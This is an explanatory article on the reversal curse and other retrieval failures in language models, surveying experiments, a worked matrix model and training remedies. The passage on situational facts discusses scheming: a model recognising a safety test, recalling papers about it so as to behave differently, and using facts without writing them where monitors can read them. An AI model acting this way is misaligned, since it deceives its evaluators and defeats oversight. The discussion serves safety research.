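# Facts a language model has stored but cannot recall by reasoning: the reversal curse and other failures of retrieval cues

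## What does it mean for a model to know a fact it cannot recall?

A large language model picks up many facts from its training text and can answer questions about them without looking anything up. Whether it answers correctly depends partly on the words in the prompt. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but it failed to produce "Tom Cruise" when given her name and asked for her son's. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) uses this pair of questions to illustrate the failure in its title, which is that training a model on "A is B" does not by itself teach it to produce A when given B.

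Both questions concern the same fact. A database with one column for sons and another for mothers could answer either, because a user can search it by either column. Berglund and colleagues note that a model like GPT-4 reverses the fact perfectly well when the sentence about Cruise and his mother is in its prompt. So GPT-4 had stored the fact and could do the inference, but it still failed to answer the reverse question.

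For most users, such a gap means a wrong or invented answer. It also matters to AI safety researchers because some of the facts a model has stored are about the model itself, such as who trains it and how they test it, and the model can use those facts only if it can recall them.

### Weights, context and cues

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, it runs a calculation called the forward pass, which gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the pass again. The calculation uses the model's weights and its context. The weights are billions of numbers that training has already fixed. The context is all the text available to the model at that moment: the user's question, any instructions from the developer, and whatever the model has already written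 in reply.

In training, the model does the same exercise on real text, predicting each next token. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable after the preceding words. Over a very large amount of text, the weights come to hold much of what the text was about. The weights are also called parameters, so this stored information is called the model's parametric knowledge. It consists of tendencies to continue certain texts in certain ways, rather than a list of facts, and a fact comes out only when something in the context, called a cue, triggers the right tendency. For GPT-4, "Tom Cruise's mother" was a cue for "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", but her name was not a cue for his.

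A model's weights normally do not change after training. If the model tries again or tries for longer, it draws on the same stored information, and only the context is different.

If a fact can sit in the weights without coming out, researchers need some way to tell that it is there. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, propose a test that looks only at behaviour. They take a fact from a Wikipedia article, a source that most models have very likely trained on, and give the model the article's text up to the point just before the answer. The model then has to continue the sentence or, in a second version, answer a question placed at the end of the same passage. The answer itself never appears in the passage. They sample eight responses to each question *q* and compute a grade from the number correct, *c*, and the number incorrect, *i*:

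g(q) = c / (c + i)

A fact counts as encoded if the grade exceeds 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks. It counts as known only if the grade exceeds 0.5 on each of four ordinary questions, which come without the helpful passage. Two are forward questions, whose cue came before the answer in the source text ("Where did the band Oasis play their first gig?"). The other two are reverse questions, whose cue came after the answer ("Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?").

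All four questions test recall, which means producing a stored fact in answer to a question that does not contain it. Recognition means picking out or confirming the right answer when it is shown. Calderon and colleagues test recognition with multiple-choice versions of the questions, which list the right answer with three plausible wrong ones. A model can recognize an answer it fails to recall, and this often happens with reverse questions.

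On this usage, a model does not "know" a fact that it has encoded but cannot recall. Someone could instead say that the model knows the fact but can't get at it, and no measurement would distinguish the two descriptions. A more serious problem is that the encoding test may not measure storage, since a model might complete the passage by guessing well or by working the answer out from other facts. Calderon and colleagues addressed most of this problem by choosing facts that are hard to guess and switching off the models' written reasoning for this part. The test is weaker at showing that a fact is not stored. A model that fails on one passage might have succeeded on another, so whether a fact counts as encoded depends on the best cue anyone has tried.

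### Writing down one fact to reach the next

A model's own words become part of its context, so they can serve as cues. This is a large part of why chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, helps with questions of fact. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, a primer by Owain Evans of the research group Truthful AI (2026), illustrates this with the question of who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born.

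A model that reasons in writing starts from the singer's name and the word "born", which together are a good cue for her year of birth, and it writes "1989". The year was not in the question, but it is now in the context. Together with "Nobel Prize for literature", it is a good cue for Camilo José Cela, and the model writes his name. Each step is a simple look-up. Writing a stored fact into the chain of thought so that later steps can use it is called verbalized recall.

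Without the written steps, the model has to do both look-ups in a single forward pass. That pass runs through a fixed number of layers in sequence, and the second look-up cannot start until the first has produced the year. During Evans's 2023 talk, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, an audience member suggested that the first fact may emerge too late, with too few layers left to use it. Evans shared the intuition but did not yet have the experiments to settle it. Writing down "1989" removes this problem because the model starts a new pass with the year already in its context.

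The same gap can affect a longer question, such as who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was born. The answer is John Steinbeck, in 1962. A model with GPT-4's gap may have stored Tom Cruise's year of birth and the list of laureates, and may be able to recall both from the usual cues. But it can't use either until the name "Tom Cruise" is in its context, and the only cue in the question is his mother's name, which doesn't prompt the model to recall his. (Newer models have probably seen the Cruise example in both orders because it has become well known, but the difficulty remains for any fact with the same gap.) Verbalized recall can help a model reach facts that the question doesn't cue directly, but the existing context must cue the first fact it writes. Asked in the same talk what chain of thought could do, Evans made a similar point: "It can be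 very difficult to know which facts to retrieve."

A model can sometimes find its own cue by writing down loosely related facts until one of them helps it recall the answer. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect factual priming and finds that it occurs even on simple questions with no intermediate steps. When the related facts are wrong, the final answer is more likely to be wrong too. A model can also guess several candidates and check each one. Once it has written "Tom Cruise", it has the forward cue and can check whether his mother's name matches the one in the question.

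*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) argues that the right reasoning for recall is whatever brings out the fact, whether or not it is a deduction. It also reports that reasoning models do not produce their best reasoning of this kind by default. A model that fails to recall a fact after thinking may therefore have thought in an unhelpful way, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that it cannot recall the fact.

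### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Answering the Taylor Swift question without written steps is an example of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses facts it learned in training that are neither in the prompt nor in its written reasoning. Evans adds that reaching the conclusion should take some non-trivial reasoning, so repeating a memorised sentence doesn't count. Evans concedes that researchers often cannot be sure whether a model has reasoned or repeated something it memorised. They therefore choose questions, like this one, that combine facts in a way unlikely to appear anywhere in the training text.

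The model might fetch the separate facts and combine them during the forward pass. Or training might already have combined them, so that the model has only one fact to fetch when the question arrives. In the 2023 talk, Evans thought a model was very unlikely to combine a chain of a hundred premises in the forward pass, which leaves training as the only plausible candidate for long chains.

Some of the facts a model might use in this way are situational facts, which are facts about the model itself or its circumstances, such as which company developed it, how its training worked, whether the present conversation is a test, or what input triggers a behaviour it learned in training. Storing such a fact in the weights is not quite enough for the model to use it. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) borrow an analogy from philosophy. Brad Pitt wakes up with total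 amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. A model could likewise have stored a detailed account of how a certain company tests a certain model, but not use it because it doesn't know that it is that model.

This bears directly on scheming, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend and hides the fact, for instance by behaving well in safety tests and differently after release. To adapt its behaviour to its circumstances, a model needs information about them when it acts. Its training data may well include papers that describe a given safety test, but the test's prompts do not mention those papers, so the model must identify the test and recall the papers without an obvious cue. Berglund and colleagues observe that if the prompt opened by naming the test and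 the paper behind it, both recalling the paper and cheating would be easy. If a model can use a fact only by writing it into its chain of thought, people or other programs can read it there, but they cannot if the model uses the fact out of context, without writing it down. If nothing in the context leads the model to the fact, it will behave, as far as that fact is concerned, like a model that never learned it. Some strategic behaviour does not depend on recall, though, because some tests are artificial enough for a model to recognise from the prompt alone.

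### How far human memory is a guide

People also store things they can't produce on demand, and much of the vocabulary here comes from psychology. The distinction between storage and retrieval is fairly recent even in that field. Koriat (2000), in *Control Processes in Remembering*, points out that classical learning theory, which was based mainly on animal research, did not distinguish the two.

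In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) used an experiment on 929 high-school students to separate what is stored in memory (availability) from what can be recalled (accessibility). The students heard lists of up to 48 words, with a category name (such as "weapons" or "crimes") before each word or small group of words. Half of them then got an answer sheet with the category names, and the other half got one with blank lines. When the list had 48 words in 48 categories, the category names raised recall by 126 percent, or nearly 20 words. The other students must have stored those extra words too, but lacked the cues to recall them.

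Which cue works depends on what was present during learning. In *Associative Encoding and Retrieval* (Thomson and Tulving, 1970), students studied words alongside weakly related partners, such as BLACK with "train". With "train" as the cue, they later recalled about 18 words in 24. When the experimenters unexpectedly switched to a much more natural cue, such as "white", recall fell to between 5 and 6, no better than with no cue. (In a first version of the experiment, the natural cues did help somewhat, perhaps because some students had ignored the partner words.) Work like this led to Tulving and Thomson's encoding specificity principle, which says that a cue is effective to the extent that it "matches or overlaps the memory trace", in the wording of a UCF Pressbooks textbook. The principle is also a fair first description of a language model if the training text takes the place of the memory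 trace.

Calderon and colleagues draw two further parallels. In a tip-of-the-tongue state, a person fails to find a name but, as Koriat (1995) describes it, is convinced that they know it and could recall it with enough time and effort. This resembles a model that finds an answer only after thinking. The related feeling of knowing is a person's sense that they would recognise an answer they can't recall, and models do recognise answers they fail to produce. The likeness is only outward, because a correct choice among four options does not show that the model sensed beforehand that it would choose correctly. Recognition is not always easier than recall for people either. In Tulving's *When is recall higher than recognition?*, sixteen people learned 48 word pairs perfectly and then failed to recognise about a tenth of the words they had learned to recall.

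The analogy fails for reversed facts. People do find backward recall harder, as with reciting the alphabet from Z, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as the one in language models. If anything, people reverse associations without being asked. van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues (2025), in *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, showed 31 people pairs of pictures and sounds in a fixed order over three days and then scanned their brains. Their brains showed a surprise response to mismatched pairs in both the learned order and the reverse order. Macaques showed the response only in the learned order, though only two were tested. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, set up a task in which reversing a learned pair led to the wrong choice. People reversed the pairs anyway, and their accuracy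 dropped from 75 percent to 58 percent on the trials where this hurt them.

These experiments measure surprise or a choice between two options, not recall of a name. The nearest equivalent to these measures in a language model is the probability it gives to the correct name. When Berglund and colleagues taught models new facts in one order and tested them in the other, the models gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name.

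## What is the reversal curse, and how firm is the evidence?

The comparison with random names comes from the first of three experiments in *The Reversal Curse*. Two members of the team, Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland, had noticed the effect while working on *Taken out of context*, and the new paper set out to pin it down. Berglund and colleagues define the curse in terms of probability. Suppose a model has trained on sentences that put a name before a description, such as "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space". Someone then gives it the description and looks at which names it might produce. The model has the reversal curse if

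P(right name | description) ≤ P(random name | description)

where P is the probability the model gives to a name after the description. This is a strong claim. A model that never produced the right answer would still escape the curse, on this definition, if training had made the right name even slightly more probable than the others.

### Invented people, described in one order

Real facts make a poor test, because nobody outside the developer knows in which order the training text gave them. Berglund and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 make up people, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". They sorted the facts at random into three sets of 30. In the first set the name always came before the description, and in the second it always came after. The third set gave each fact both ways, in separate documents,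 as a hint to the model that facts of this kind work in both directions. With 30 paraphrases of each fact in each order it appeared in, this made 3,600 short documents. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, on the whole collection. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of new text.)

They tested the facts from the two one-way sets in ten new wordings each. They also repeated the exercise with more facts and more paraphrases on the smallest GPT-3. The scores are the percentage of answers that matched exactly:

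| Order in training | Model and number of facts per set | Question in the trained order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, 30 facts | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, 30 facts | 96.7 | 0.1 |
| Name first | GPT-3, 350 million parameters, 100 facts | 9.8 | 0.0 |
| Description first | GPT-3, 350 million parameters, 100 facts | 99.9 | 0.0 |

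Exact matching makes some of these numbers hard to interpret. When the answer was a description, the model had to reproduce it word for word, so a correct paraphrase counted as wrong. This probably explains much of the 50.0 and the 9.8. Questions that give a description and ask for a name allow a clean comparison. The large model got 96.7 percent of these right when the description had come first in training and none when the name had come first. Random guessing among the thirty correct names would have scored about 3 percent.

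A model with zero accuracy could still have learned a weak association that puts the right name in second or fiftieth place. To check for this, Berglund and colleagues compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the same set, in four sizes of GPT-3 with three training runs each. In nearly all the runs, both names had an average log-probability of around −10, or roughly one chance in tens of thousands. None of the twelve comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and in eleven the random name was slightly more likely, whereas a hidden association would favor the right name. With only thirty facts per run, the tests might have missed a very small effect.

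To get the models to generalise, the team tried twenty combinations of training settings on the smallest GPT-3 and a dozen more on Llama-7b, one of Meta's early open models, but reverse accuracy stayed near zero. Prompt tuning, which trains a short artificial prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged, had the same result. The team acknowledges that this can't prove that no setting works.

### Does "A is B" even imply "B is A"?

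Several commenters on *LLMs trained on “A is B” fail to learn “B is A”*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues' LessWrong post presenting the paper, objected to the logic, since an apple can be red without red being the apple. One argued that people who reverse a sentence about a chancellor rely on what they know about chancellors rather than on a general rule about the word "is". The same commenter added that if the reversed sentence never appears in the training text, its absence is some evidence against it.

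This criticism seems right about the wording. The original abstract included the phrase "a basic failure of logical deduction", which Berglund and colleagues dropped from the abstract of the version they published in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They also concede in the paper that no test of this kind can show what a model has deduced, because models learn to predict what people write, whether or not it is true.

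The objection does much less damage to the remaining claim, which is about statistics. Writers vary the order in which they put things, so if one text contains "A is B", "B is A" is more likely to appear somewhere else. A model that had learned this regularity would make the reversed sentence at least slightly more probable, but the twelve comparisons show no such increase. A coauthor added in the discussion that a model ought to link two names in both directions even when the relation between them doesn't reverse, because the link would be useful. If A is B's mother, B can't be A's mother, but B very probably knows A.

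In the paper's third experiment, which avoids the word "is", Berglund and colleagues trained Llama-1 models of three sizes on 1,100 instructions for answering particular questions. Two versions of the data gave equivalent instructions in different orders. One put the question first, as in 'Answer "What was your favorite book as a child?" with "Charlotte's Web"', and the other put the answer first, as in 'Answer with "Charlotte's Web" when you see "What was your favorite book as a child?"' For 1,000 of the instructions, the data also included the question followed by its answer, which gave the models many examples of how to carry out such an instruction. On the other 100 questions, models trained on question-first instructions answered correctly more than 80 percent of the time, and those trained on answer-first instructions less than 7 percent. The researchers attribute even these few successes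 to chance, since a model that picks a plausible answer from those it has learned will sometimes be right.

### Models trained from scratch

All of this evidence comes from fine-tuning, which another reader of the forum post suspected was the problem. Before GPT-3 is fine-tuned on facts about Daphne Barrington, it has already learned to treat an unfamiliar name as nobody in particular, and a little fine-tuning has to overcome that. The reader predicted that, at least for strong models, the order would matter less if the facts were part of the original training.

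A few days after *The Reversal Curse* came out, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) published *Physics of Language Models*, for which they trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography opened with the person's name and gave their birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and employer's city in six sentences. The reverse questions listed some or all of these details and asked for the name.

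The training also included reverse questions with answers about half of the people, up to 50,000, as examples of the task. The researchers then asked the same kinds of question about the other half, for whom the models had trained only on the biographies. Accuracy was near zero, even on the easiest version, which listed every detail and asked only for the first name, out of 400 possible ones.

The models failed at reverse questions even though they had stored the facts. With five differently worded and shuffled biographies per person, similar models answered forward questions about people they had not practised on with an average accuracy above 96 percent. Allen-Zhu and Li tested reverse questions with 16 versions of the biographies, and with the questions mixed into the initial training instead of added afterwards. They also tested other model designs, models about five times larger, and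 up to five million people. Reverse accuracy stayed near zero in all these tests, and improved only when they rewrote the biographies so that some of the details came before the first appearance of the name.

Some of the 16 versions repeated the full name at the start of every sentence, so a birth date at the end of one sentence came directly before the name at the start of the next. In a sense, that text contains both orders. In the forum discussion, a co-author of *The Reversal Curse* argued that text of the form "A is B. A is also C" falls outside the curse for this reason. Yet Allen-Zhu and Li's models failed after training on such text. This is probably because the name is already in the context by the second sentence, so the model can predict it by copying, without learning a link from the date. If so, counting how often B comes before A in a training set will overestimate how many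 facts a model can recall from B.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that generative language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period". This claim goes further than their experiments, which used models far smaller than GPT-4 and one very regular kind of text. But the complaint about fine-tuning does not apply to them, because the models had no earlier training to overcome and had thousands of worked examples of reversal to learn from.

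### Tracing an answer back to its training text

A different method, influence functions, gives evidence about ordinary training text. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied it to models of up to 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates how much a given training text contributes to a given answer, without retraining the model. Roughly, it estimates how much the answer's log-probability would change if that text had slightly more weight in the training data.

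The researchers looked for the texts with the most influence on the answer "George Washington" to a prompt about the first President of the United States. These texts varied widely in phrasing but consistently mentioned the presidency before the name. To test this pattern, the researchers wrote sentences about an invented fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much each would influence the model's ability to supply the name. Rewording a sentence made little difference as long as the name still came last, but putting the name first reduced the influence sharply.

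The flipped sentence still had some influence. To test whether the model had learned a weak backward link, the researchers deleted the phrase about the presidency from that sentence but kept the name, and the influence stayed the same. The sentence had therefore helped only by making the model more likely to produce the words "Zorald Pfaff", not by connecting them with Astrobia. A second invented fact, about a substance called gleem, gave the same result.

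The effect also appears in translation. For a prompt that asked the 52-billion-parameter model to translate English into Mandarin, the most influential training texts mostly gave an English sentence followed by its Mandarin translation. According to Grosse and colleagues, swapping the two languages cut the influence at least tenfold. In the example they print in full, influence fell less, from 0.116 to 0.030. But the Mandarin sentences alone scored 0.020, so the English added very little when it came second.

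An influence function approximates what happens close to the model's final weights, and Grosse and colleagues accept that a full training run might teach models to generalise across word orders in ways the method can't detect. The models were also private, so outsiders can't repeat the measurements. Still, the method has almost nothing in common with fine-tuning on invented celebrities, so the two are unlikely to share the same errors.

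The Zorald Pfaff check is also useful for judging an apparent counterexample. A blogger fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on made-up facts about Tom Cruise, training on whole sentences, and found that the model could sometimes produce the name when given the fact. According to the discussion under the forum post, the same method failed for Uriah Hawthorne, and Berglund and colleagues pointed out that training on a single name may simply make a model say "Tom Cruise" more often, whatever the question. To show a real reversal, the experiment would need several names and a check that each description produces the matching name.

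### The celebrity test

The question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer comes from the remaining experiment, the only one of the three that tests real facts and also the weakest. Berglund and colleagues call its conclusions tentative. They asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. It named the parent 79 percent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked GPT-4 to name a child of each of these parents. Because it might name a sibling, they asked ten times and counted a success if the celebrity came up at least once. GPT-4 succeeded for 33 percent of the pairs, compared with 28 percent without this allowance.

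The two headline figures cover different sets of pairs. The 79 percent covers all the parents GPT-4 was asked to name, while the 33 percent covers only those it had already named. Its forward score on that shorter list is 100 percent by construction, so some drop in the reverse direction is expected. But selection can't explain a drop of this size. If both directions were equally easy overall, and success in one were unrelated to success in the other, GPT-4 would have scored 79 percent on the reverse questions. It would have scored even higher if success in one direction made success in the other more likely, as one would expect. So the gap is real, but its cause is uncertain.

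GPT-4 may be worse at naming the child because OpenAI trained it not to reveal information about private individuals, which most parents of celebrities are. To check this, the researchers tested the same pairs on Llama-1 models, which had no such training. These models were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

Fame is harder to rule out as an explanation. "Tom Cruise" points to one person, whereas there may be many people called Mary Lee Pfeiffer, and a model would have to work out which of them has a famous son. Her name is also rare in training text, whichever name comes first, so it could be a poor cue for reasons unrelated to reversal. The example is also flawed because different sources call Cruise's mother by different names, as one of the authors conceded in the forum discussion.

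The experiments with invented people largely avoid this problem, since nobody in them is famous. Among tests on real text, Allen-Zhu and Li's test on Jane Austen's novels addresses it best. They gave GPT-4 a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* and asked for the one after it or the one before it. It got the next sentence right 65.9 percent of the time and the previous sentence 0.8 percent. The two sentences in most neighbouring pairs are about equally well known, and almost every copy of the novel prints them in the same order. (People would find the second task hard too, so this isn't evidence of a difference between models and people.) In one anecdote, the famous name was the cue that failed. A reader of the forum post had asked ChatGPT for what work Ed Witten won a Fields Medal in 1990, and it replied that he had never won one. When asked who won the medal that year, it included Witten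 in the list.

The Cruise example is also useless for testing newer models, because it became so famous that the web now states the fact in both orders. Zero To Mastery's *Exercise*, a lesson from an online coding school, dates this change to about September 2023. Current models still have more trouble with reverse questions than with forward ones, but the gap is smaller than in 2023. Calderon and colleagues have since measured the gap on facts from Wikipedia.

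### Reversing a fact that is already on the page

These failures do not appear when the fact is in the context. Berglund and colleagues put their invented facts into GPT-3's prompt one at a time, after three worked examples, and asked for the reverse. They tested four model sizes and both orders. Accuracy was 100 percent in seven of the eight cases and 96.67 percent in the eighth, with the smallest model.

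That smallest model has 350 million parameters, about 1/500 as many as the largest, so the inference itself is evidently easy. This implies that better reasoning alone won't fix the problem but that a search engine usually will, by adding the missing sentence to the model's prompt.

Without a search engine, a model that reasons in writing can sometimes get round the problem by using a different cue. Allen-Zhu and Li found that ChatGPT could often give the Bible verse before a given verse, although it failed at the same task with Austen. For the Bible, it wrote down the given verse's number, subtracted one, and recalled the verse with the new number. This required no backward recall, because Bibles on the web print the numbers sometimes before the verses and sometimes after them, which makes each a good cue for the other.

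It is unclear how much the curse matters in everyday use. In the discussion under the post by Berglund and colleagues, one of them remarked that it can't be much of a handicap, since nobody had noticed it before and training text gives many facts in both orders. Another participant went further and argued that any reverse question worth asking will eventually appear in the training text, so a model can learn the answer. Someone replied that this works for facts people already care about, but not for facts that are recent, underrated or misunderstood, because few documents mention them and those few may all state them in the same order. Many facts about a new model's own training and testing are probably of this kind.

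## Why does training store a fact in one direction, and can that be changed?

Training on "A is B" strengthens the link from A to B and leaves the link from B to A roughly where it was. A model small enough to work through by hand shows how this can happen. It reads one word and predicts the next. Each word x has two vectors, or lists of numbers: e_x stands for the word when it is the cue, and u_x stands for it when it is a possible answer. A square table of numbers, the matrix M, connects cues to answers. The score of word y after word x is

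score(y after x) = u_y · M e_x

Here M turns the cue's vector into a new vector, and the score is the dot product of that new vector with the answer vector of y. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For vectors of length one, it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The model converts the scores into probabilities, and adding 1 to a word's score multiplies its odds relative to any other word by about 2.7.

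Suppose the word vectors stay fixed and training adjusts only M. When A comes before B in the training text, the procedure changes M in the direction that raises the log-probability of B fastest. A little calculus gives the change:

ΔM = η (u_B − ū) e_Aᵀ

Here η is the step size, and ū is the mean of all the answer vectors, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each word. The raised T means that the two vectors multiply to form a table, where each entry is the product of one number from each vector. After this step, a cue that resembles e_A produces an output closer to u_B and further from the model's earlier guesses.

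Putting ΔM into the formula for the score gives the change in each direction:

change for B after A = η × [u_B · (u_B − ū)] × (e_A · e_A)

change for A after B = η × [u_A · (u_B − ū)] × (e_A · e_B)

If all the vectors have length one and the model does not yet favour any word, both factors in the first line are close to 1, so the forward score rises by about η. The reverse score changes in proportion to e_A · e_B, the overlap between the two cues. If they are at right angles, it does not change at all, however long training goes on. Random vectors are nearly at right angles, and in 1,000 dimensions the overlap between two of them is typically about 1/√1000, or 0.03, in size. The factor in square brackets is another overlap of about this size, so the reverse change is about a thousandth the size of the forward change and equally likely to be positive or negative.

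If a model learns a fact well enough to raise the forward score by 10, the odds of B after A rise about 22,000-fold. The score of A after B moves by about 0.01, which changes its odds by one percent, up or down. Other words' scores after B move by similar amounts, so A gains no advantage over a random name, which matches what Berglund and colleagues found in GPT-3. Learning a thousand other facts equally well would move the score of A after B by about 0.3 in total, again in a random direction, hiding any effect of the first fact.

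The fact can still be recovered from M. Swapping M's rows and columns and multiplying the result by u_B gives a vector that matches e_A better than it matches any other cue's vector. But the model never does this calculation when it predicts a word. To predict A from B, it needs a separate term in M, (u_A − ū) e_Bᵀ, and in this model only training on B followed by A adds that term.

### From one matrix to a transformer

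Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, analysed nearly the same model. They too drew the word vectors at random and kept them fixed, but they gave each word a single vector for both roles. (The two overlaps in the calculation above are then the same number, so their product is positive instead of random in sign, but it is no larger.) Their training data also gave the model more help. Every pair except one appeared in both orders, so the model had a chance to learn that the orders go together. For the missing order, they proved that

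reverse loss now / reverse loss at the start ≥ (training loss now / training loss at the start)^ε

where the loss is the negative log-probability of the right answer, and ε can be as small as one likes if the vectors have enough dimensions. With ε at 0.01, training loss could fall a thousandfold and the reverse loss would fall by at most 7 percent.

Zhu and colleagues proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer, a much simplified version of the network behind most language models. On three-token sentences, the probability of the right answer approaches 1 in the trained order and never exceeds chance in the reverse order. By the same analysis, a model that learns separately that A leads to B and that B leads to C can't go straight from A to C, but it can if it first writes down B. They then trained a 24-layer model on 200 pairs, 140 of them in both orders and 60 in only one. The model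 never did better than chance on the orders it hadn't seen.

The proofs assume that names are one token long and that the word vectors are either fixed or replaced by a table in which training can adjust the link between each pair of words separately. A real model learns its word vectors and shares weights between facts, so a varied enough training set might teach it a general rule for reversing. The hand-worked model makes the same simplifications and also leaves out attention, multiple layers and the words for the relation ("mother", "son"). It shows that ordinary training doesn't automatically teach reversal, but it doesn't rule out that a transformer could learn it.

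Researchers have proposed several explanations for why real models don't, and one concerns how they store facts. The closest thing to M in a transformer is its feed-forward layers. Each layer compares an incoming vector with a large set of stored patterns, called keys, and when a key matches, the layer adds the attached value to its output. On this account, summarised in *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the curse arises because a key leads to its value but the value does not lead back to the key.

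*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) and *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) argue for a second explanation, based on the training objective. For any consistent set of probabilities, the probability of a text that contains both A and B equals both P(A) × P(B given A) and P(B) × P(A given B). But predicting the next word of "A is B" trains only the factors in the first product.

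Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, instead attribute the reversal curse to how a model represents people and things. A model forms one internal representation of Tom Cruise when it reads his name as the subject of a sentence, and another when it is about to produce his name. They conjecture that the model fails to bind the two into a single concept. In the hand-worked model, the two representations are e_A and u_A, which are unrelated.

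The first two explanations are compatible, since if a model's storage is one-way, an objective that trains one direction will store each fact only in that direction. Together they imply that the solution is to train the other direction as well. If Wang and Sun are right, however, a model with one consistent representation of each person should be able to reverse a fact it has seen in only one order.

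### Training the missing direction

The most direct remedy is to train on the text backwards as well as forwards. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, did this with several ways of cutting up the text. In a small test, they paired names made of code words, gave the model half of the pairs in both orders, and tested it on the missing order of the rest. These are the percentages it got right:

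| Training text | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal order only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Normal, plus every word reversed | 95.8 | 16.9 | 2.0 |
| Normal, plus reversed with names kept whole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Reversing every word turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", but a later question will contain the name in its normal order. This probably explains why the method works only for short names. Kitouni and colleagues found the same problem when they reversed text token by token, and backward recall stayed at zero in their tests.

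One way to reverse training text is to cut it into random pieces of up to 25 tokens and reverse the order of the pieces, keeping the words inside each piece in order. Training on text reversed this way made a 7-billion-parameter model more accurate on the invented celebrities from *The Reversal Curse*. When the name had come first in training and the model had to supply it from the description, accuracy rose from 0 to 99 percent. When the description had come first and the model had to supply it from the name, accuracy rose from 4 to 70 percent. Keeping only names whole and reversing everything else raised accuracy on this second task to just 6 percent, because it scrambled the descriptions.

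Reverse training does not make every cue work, however. On Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, it raised recall of the full name from 0 to 99 percent when the question listed all six details. When the question gave only a birth date, the model still scored zero. In a reversed biography, the name comes after all the other details, so the model learns to produce it from the whole set.

Lv and colleagues changed the training objective but kept the text the same. They used GLM, which can be trained either to predict the next word or to fill in a hidden stretch of text using the words on both sides. After next-word training on the same invented celebrities, two sizes of GLM scored 0 percent on supplying names from descriptions. After training to fill gaps, they scored 88 and 74 percent. The team also adapted Llama models to a similar objective, which raised their scores from 0 to about 70 percent.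 Since each model had the same data both times, this is good evidence that the objective matters. The method did not help when the descriptions had come first in training, and it raised accuracy only from 5.3 to 6.5 percent on maths problems that require working backwards from the answer.

Seeing the words on both sides isn't enough for a model to recall a fact in both directions. In a test by Kitouni and colleagues, models trained to restore a fixed share of hidden words answered only about a fifth of the questions correctly in either direction. When the share varied at random between none and all of the words, they answered every question correctly. On 10,000 biographies, models trained with a varying share recalled the full name from the birth date alone 68 percent of the time, compared with zero for next-word training, though learning this took many times longer than learning the forward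 direction. Because much of the text was sometimes hidden, the model must at times have had to predict a name from little more than the birth date.

Masked diffusion models train in much the same way. They generate text by starting with every word hidden and filling in the words over several steps, in any order. Researchers had hoped that such models would escape the curse, and He and colleagues tested this on LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. After training on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B", it answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92 percent of the time, "Who is B's child?" 47 percent of the time, and "Whose parent is B?" 25 percent of the time. They conclude that diffusion models still have the curse. But LLaDA also scored only 24 percent on "Whose child is A?", which asks for B given A, the same direction as the training text. Much of the shortfall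 may therefore come from unfamiliar wording rather than from direction. The 47 percent score is also far above the zero that left-to-right models usually get.

Diffusion models do better on reverse questions even though their training doesn't match those questions exactly. When training hides the first name in "A is B", the model has to predict A from B, but the gap comes before the cue, whereas in a reverse question it comes after. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain how the learning carries over in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. In a one-layer model, B contributes α × Y to the score of A, where α is the attention weight from the gap to B and Y measures how strongly B supports A as an answer. Hiding A in a forward sentence increases Y, which corresponds to the B-to-A term missing from the hand-worked model. The position of B affects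 α but not Y, so the reverse question can use the same Y.

This holds only if the model keeps a word's position separate from what it stores about the word. Some models add a position vector to the word's vector, so B at the end of a sentence and B at the start are different cues. When Jeon and colleagues added position vectors in a one-layer diffusion model, reverse accuracy on ten-token sequences was 11.5 percent. It was 43.1 percent with the rotary method common in today's models, and 99.8 percent with a method that only adds a number to the attention score based on the distance between tokens. A one-layer left-to-right model scored zero.

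### One stored fact or two?

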